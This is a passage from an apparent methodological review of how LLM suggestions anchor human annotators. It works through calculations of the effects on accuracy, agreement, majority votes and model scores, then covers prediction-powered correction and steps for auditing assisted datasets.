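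2. **Delays, advice on request and answering first.** A randomised experiment with an unaided group found a clear reduction in overreliance but no gain in overall accuracy, and similar designs failed in a study of psychiatric decisions.
3. **Evidence without a verdict.** It helped in one carefully designed comparison but not in a later one with more practised raters.
4. **Explanations selected for each case.** One randomised experiment supports them, on tasks unlike annotation.
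5. **Practical training.** The only favourable test here was not randomised and measured results after two days.
6. **Conflicting answers from different models.** Nobody has compared them directly with a single suggestion in annotation, and the related experiments are discouraging.
7. **General warnings and short lessons.** The results are mixed, and the small studies described here found little or no reduction in overreliance.

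Routine explanations rank below all of these. The evidence about them is extensive, but most of it suggests that they make wrong model outputs more convincing.

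## What anchored labels do to accuracy, agreement and model scores

How much suggestions damage a finished dataset depends on how readily reviewers adopt them, how accurate the LLM and the reviewers are, how many people label each item, and what the labels are for. A worked example helps to separate these factors.

### A worked example

Suppose every item needs a yes or a no. An LLM is right on 80% of items, a reviewer working alone is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The reviewer then sees the LLM's label before answering. When they would have disagreed with it, they adopt it 40% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

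An adoption rate of 40% is realistic. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment on student grades, the published accuracies imply that workers gave up about 38% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and about 37% of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

Suppose a reviewer working alone would label 85 of 100 items correctly, an LLM would label 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the LLM would be right on 12 items (80% of the reviewer's 15 errors), and only the reviewer would be right on 17 (85% of the LLM's 20 errors). If the reviewer adopts the LLM's label on 40% of the items in each group, this corrects 4.8 errors and introduces 6.8, so the reviewer's accuracy falls from 85% to 83%.

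If someone scored the LLM against labels this reviewer made without suggestions, the two would both be right on 68 items and both be wrong on 3, so the LLM would seem to be 71% accurate. With suggestions, the reviewer adopts the LLM's label on 40% of the other 29 items, which raises the score to 82.6%.

Two unaided reviewers agree when both are right (0.85², or 72.25%) or both are wrong (0.15², or 2.25%), so they agree on 74.5% of items. With suggestions, we need to treat the LLM's right and wrong labels separately:

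- Where the LLM is right, each reviewer is right 91% of the time (85% plus 40% of the remaining 15%). Two reviewers agree on 83.6% of these items.
- Where the LLM is wrong, each reviewer is right 51% of the time (60% of 85%). Two reviewers agree on 50% of these items.

Since the LLM is right on 80% of items, overall agreement is 0.8 × 83.6% + 0.2 × 50%, or 76.9%.

The same split gives the accuracy of a majority vote among five reviewers. Without suggestions, the majority is right on 97.3% of items. With suggestions, the majority is right on 99.4% of the items the LLM got right but only 51.9% of the items the LLM got wrong, or 89.9% overall. The table repeats the calculation for other adoption rates.

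| Adoption rate | One reviewer's accuracy | LLM's score on that reviewer's labels | Agreement between two reviewers | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 71.0% | 74.5% | 97.3% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 95.0% |
| 40% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 76.9% | 89.9% |
| 60% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

At 40% adoption, each reviewer loses only two points of accuracy, but the majority vote loses more than seven. Voting works well for unaided reviewers because they make mistakes on different items. When they all see the same LLM suggestions, their mistakes concentrate on the items the LLM got wrong. Because of this one-way drift, adding reviewers helps little. A majority of 101 unaided reviewers would almost never be wrong, but with suggestions it would be right on only about 58% of the items the LLM got wrong, and on 92% of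 all items.

At a slightly higher adoption rate, above 41%, extra reviewers lower the panel's accuracy. Each reviewer is then more likely to be wrong than right on the LLM's errors, so a larger panel is more likely to repeat them. With 50% adoption, a majority vote of five reviewers is right on 87% of items and a majority vote of 101 is right on 81%, hardly better than the LLM alone. This is a good reason to show each annotator the output of a different tool, as Bernhard and colleagues did, though it helps only where the tools make different mistakes.

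### When suggestions improve the labels

The reviewer's new accuracy is a weighted average of the two original accuracies:

accuracy with suggestions = (1 − adoption rate) × reviewer's accuracy + adoption rate × LLM's accuracy

Unselective adoption therefore helps a single reviewer whenever the LLM is more accurate than the reviewer, and it has no net effect on accuracy when they are equally accurate. With a 95% accurate LLM, the reviewer improves from 85% to 89%. The break-even point is the same whether or not their errors are related. If the LLM is right on ten more items than the reviewer, the items only the LLM gets right must outnumber those only the reviewer gets right by ten.

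An LLM has to be more accurate to help a panel than to help a single reviewer. With the 95% accurate LLM and 40% adoption, a majority vote of five reviewers is right 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% without suggestions. The LLM has to be about 95.7% accurate for the panel to do as well with suggestions as without them. So a project with one reviewer per item and a project with five could reasonably make opposite decisions about using the same LLM.

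Adoption can also be selective. Let r be the chance that a reviewer who disagrees with a right suggestion adopts it, and w the chance that one who disagrees with a wrong suggestion adopts it. With unrelated errors, a single reviewer's accuracy rises when

r / w > (reviewer's accuracy × LLM's error rate) / (reviewer's error rate × LLM's accuracy)

For the 80% LLM, the threshold is 17/12, or about 1.42. Reviewers who adopt 60% of the right suggestions they disagree with and 30% of the wrong ones reach 87.1% accuracy, better than either the reviewer or the LLM alone. For the 95% LLM, the threshold is 0.30, so reviewers could be three times as willing to adopt its wrong suggestions as its right ones and still gain accuracy.

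When the LLM is less accurate than the reviewer, overlapping errors raise the threshold for selective adoption. If both are wrong on 8 items in 100 instead of 3, the LLM can correct only 7 of the reviewer's errors and can turn 12 right answers into wrong ones, so the threshold rises to 1.71. A project shouldn't assume that its reviewers will reach that threshold, because the ratio was about 1 both in the experiment on student grades and among the doctors who diagnosed eardrums.

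### Why agreement is a poor check

Inter-annotator agreement, which projects often report as evidence that their labels are reliable, can rise or hold steady while the labels get worse. In the example, agreement rises from 74.5% to 76.9% even though the labels become less accurate. At 20% adoption, agreement barely changes because some reviewers follow the LLM's wrong labels and others don't, but the majority label has already lost more than two points of accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers can treat high agreement among assisted annotators as a good sign only if they are confident that the LLM's reading is more correct than people's.

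Agreement can also rise for good reasons. Berzak and colleagues had pairs of students annotate Penn Treebank sentences from scratch, then had two other students each review one of the annotations. The review raised agreement on heads and relations from 88.3% to 90.3%. The two annotations of each sentence had no shared starting point, so the improvement probably came from reviewers correcting slips.

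When reviewers see the same suggestion, their unanimous labels are less certain than they seem. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and a project accepts any label on which five assisted reviewers agree. If the project treats them as five independent people who are each right 83% of the time, it will expect about one in 2,800 accepted labels to be wrong. In the example, about one in 90 is actually wrong.

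Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this. If the people or models checking a label share a persistent bias, treating their judgements as independent can produce arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label. Asking one more person to pass or fail the label may reveal nothing, because a correct label and a tempting wrong one would both pass. Getting a fresh label can sometimes help distinguish them, if the bias affects it differently. Their method jointly tracks the probability that the label is right and the probability of a shared bias. In simulations where repeated checks were unreliable, this cut the combined cost of checks and errors by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two separately. The gain is small, so getting some fresh labels is probably enough for most projects.

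### Scores for the model that made the suggestions

The LLM scores 82.6% against one assisted reviewer's labels, which is close to its true accuracy of 80% only because two errors nearly cancel. The reviewer's own mistakes lower the score, and the reviewer's adoption of the LLM's labels raises it. Majority voting, the usual remedy for noisy labels, makes the inflation worse because it removes most of the effect of reviewers' own mistakes but leaves the effect of adoption. The LLM scores 78.4% against the majority of five unaided reviewers and 89.1% against the majority of five assisted reviewers.

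Anchored labels distort comparisons between models more. If a second LLM is also right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the first one's, both score 71% on one unaided reviewer's labels. On labels made with the first LLM's suggestions, the first scores 82.6% and the second 69.8%. The second would need to be right on more than 99% of items to match the first's score. If it made similar mistakes to the first, its score would also gain from the suggestions, as happened with the two parsers.

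In translation, professional post-editors correct a machine's draft, and developers later use the corrected text to judge other systems. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 English-to-Hindi segments that people had corrected from an older system's output. The corrected text was closer to the older system's draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to a newer model's translation in 23.7%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because post-editors are supposed to keep acceptable wording. But a score based on overlap with their text penalises the newer model for wording things differently, and *StalePO* found that such scores reversed the quality ranking.

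Labels can change without changing the ranking of models. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), experts and crowdworkers compared answers from different models. On 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups disagreed 23.6% of the time, yet their labels produced the same ranking of six models. *Whose Gold?* estimates an 86% probability that a shift of this size would change at least one position in a ranking of ten models. Using suggestions from one of the ranked models also favours that model, whereas changing the annotators need not favour any.

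The same problem affects tests of LLM judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. For *RITE* (2026), a test of AI agents on e-commerce tasks, three people labelled each of 100 attempts as solved or not before seeing the LLM judge's grade. After locking in their answers, they saw the grade and the reasons for it, and said whether they agreed. The majority blind label matched the judge's grade on 76 attempts. After the reveal, 84% of individual responses were "agree". Because the first figure counts majority labels and the second counts individual responses, the gap between them doesn't measure anchoring. The blind labels also showed that people considered 89 of the 100 attempts solved, while the judge considered only 69 solved, a difference that the later responses would have hidden. *RITE* sensibly treats the blind labels as the main evidence.

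A large gap between assisted and blind results can also have other causes. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score how unevenly models treat different countries. The judge's agreement with human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when the labelers had seen an earlier judge's assessment and 0.50 when they had seen none. However, half of the blind items were ones on which two LLM judges had disagreed most. On the other half, which was chosen at random, agreement was 0.69, with plausible values from 0.34 to 0.81. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the choice of items.

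### Estimates of how common something is

When reviewers adopt suggestions unselectively, the gap between the share of items they label "yes" and the LLM's share shrinks by the adoption rate. If one unaided reviewer would find a theme in 10% of passages and the LLM finds it in 30%, the same reviewer adopting 40% of the LLM's suggestions would find it in 18%. Majority voting can move the figure further.

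This calculation doesn't include the LLM's accuracy. An LLM that wrongly adds a theme as often as it wrongly omits it can make many individual labels wrong without changing the total.

Anchored labels can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose unaided reviewers find mistrust in 10% of passages from each of two neighbourhoods, while the LLM finds it in 10% from one and 30% from the other, perhaps because it misreads a local way of speaking. The assisted labels would show 10% and 18%, a difference that the unaided reviewers did not find. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of LLM labels for online conversations, found that whether errors distort a finding depends on where in the conversation they occur. Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal the distortion, and correcting for average error rates did not remove it.

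### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Researchers can use machine labels to estimate how common something is without assuming that the labels are right. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, people label a small random sample, and the researchers use it to measure and subtract the machine's average error:

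estimate = machine's average on the unlabelled items − average of (machine label − human label) on the labelled items

Suppose there are 10,000 passages, and people label a random 500 without seeing the LLM's labels. In those 500, people find a theme in 20% and the LLM finds it in 26%, so the LLM's rate is 6 points too high. The LLM finds the theme in 25% of the other 9,500, and subtracting 6 points gives an estimate of 19%.

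The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (machine label − human label) / number labelled + variance of machine label / number unlabelled)

If the LLM and the people disagree on 10% of the 500 passages, the margin is 2.9 points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 20% with a margin of 3.5 points, and matching the 2.9-point margin would take about 750 human labels. The method helps less when the LLM is less accurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the LLM's labels an adjustable weight. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

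The correction works only if the LLM has not influenced the human labels. Suppose the people who label the 500 passages see the LLM's labels and adopt them in 40% of disagreements. The LLM's measured error shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, so the estimate rises from 19% to 21.4%. Fewer disagreements also shrink the margin from 2.9 points to 2.3. The estimate looks more precise but is further from what unaided people would have found. If they adopted every suggestion, the measured error would be zero and the LLM's count would not be corrected at all.

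Unaided labels can also be wrong, and the method corrects the machine only to match them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction, in which an expert decides the right label for a random part of the human sample. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the ordinary human labels contained useful information. The expert can review disagreements more often but must also review some items on which everyone agreed, and each item's probability of selection must be known. Projects that send an expert only the disagreements don't meet this condition, and they miss the errors that everyone made.

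A project that has already collected assisted labels can still use them, because the "machine label" in the formula can be any inexpensive label, including one from an assisted reviewer. People who have not seen the suggestions can label a random sample of the same items, and the average difference between the two sets of labels is the correction.

Some tasks have no right answer to sample. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that an expert can't assign a true label if the text lacks information that the definition requires. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the target as whatever label their expert procedure would give. This works as long as readers know that the estimate refers to that target.

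Other methods do without trusted labels by combining several imperfect ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows the labels to be biased and unequally accurate, but requires their errors to be unrelated among items with the same true label and recorded features. Labels from reviewers who have seen the same suggestion will usually violate this requirement.

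### How to assess an LLM-assisted dataset

The following checks can be run on a new project or, apart from the second, on one that is already finished.

1. Collect a random unaided sample. Draw the items at random, with higher but known probabilities for rare labels, and give them to people who have never worked with the LLM's suggestions. They should follow the same instructions as the reviewers, with the same number of votes per item. For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well LLMs know their own limits, an author labelled 420 items with the automated scores hidden and settled disagreements in a separate pass. Outsiders would be better, because an author knows which result the project needs. The unaided items should also come at similar points in people's work. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or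 offensive as a task went on.

2. Plant errors. Replace some right suggestions with mistakes that the LLM is known to make, and keep them rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually suspicious. Have unaided people label the same items. In the worked example, reviewers leave 49% of wrong suggestions standing, but unaided people would make the same mistake 15% of the time. The other 34 points come from the 85% who would have been right, which gives an adoption rate of 34/85, or 40%. Correct the planted labels before releasing the data.

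3. Calculate undercorrection separately for each label. A good average can hide a theme for which reviewers accept almost anything. Count omissions as well.

4. Compare disputed labels blind. Use judges who have seen neither set of labels, as Berzak and colleagues did, and let them say that both labels are acceptable. Include some items on which the two sets agree, because both could be wrong.

The number of labels needed depends on the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two percentages, p and q, each group needs about

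7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

labels. In the worked example, the LLM's score rises from 71% on an unaided reviewer's labels to 82.6% on an assisted reviewer's. Detecting that takes about 200 labels per group. Detecting the fall in a single reviewer's accuracy from 85% to 83% takes nearly 5,300 per group, all on items with known answers. A small pilot can therefore show that suggestions are changing the labels and still be far too small to show whether they are making them worse. The loss from majority voting is easier to see, because it is larger: about 165 items per group would be enough, with five people labelling each.

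Measuring undercorrection for a single label requires wrong suggestions of that label. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 97 of them (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). If the LLM is right 95% of the time when it suggests that label, reviewers would have to go through about 1,940 such suggestions to see 97 natural errors, so planting errors saves a lot of work.

For the theme in the prediction-powered example, researchers would need about 1,160 unaided labels to get a margin of 2 points, compared with about 1,540 if they ignored the LLM. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such samples.

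All of these figures are for independent labels. If each person labels 20 items, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05 because some people are stricter than others, the project needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many labels.

A published dataset should include the name and version of the LLM, what reviewers saw and when, and how often they changed each label. It should give agreement separately for assisted and unaided labels, and any score for the LLM or a closely related model should come from the unaided ones. Readers also need to know how the unaided sample was drawn, how many planted errors reviewers caught, and the margins of error. Publishing each person's original labels alongside the final ones would let other researchers repeat the checks.
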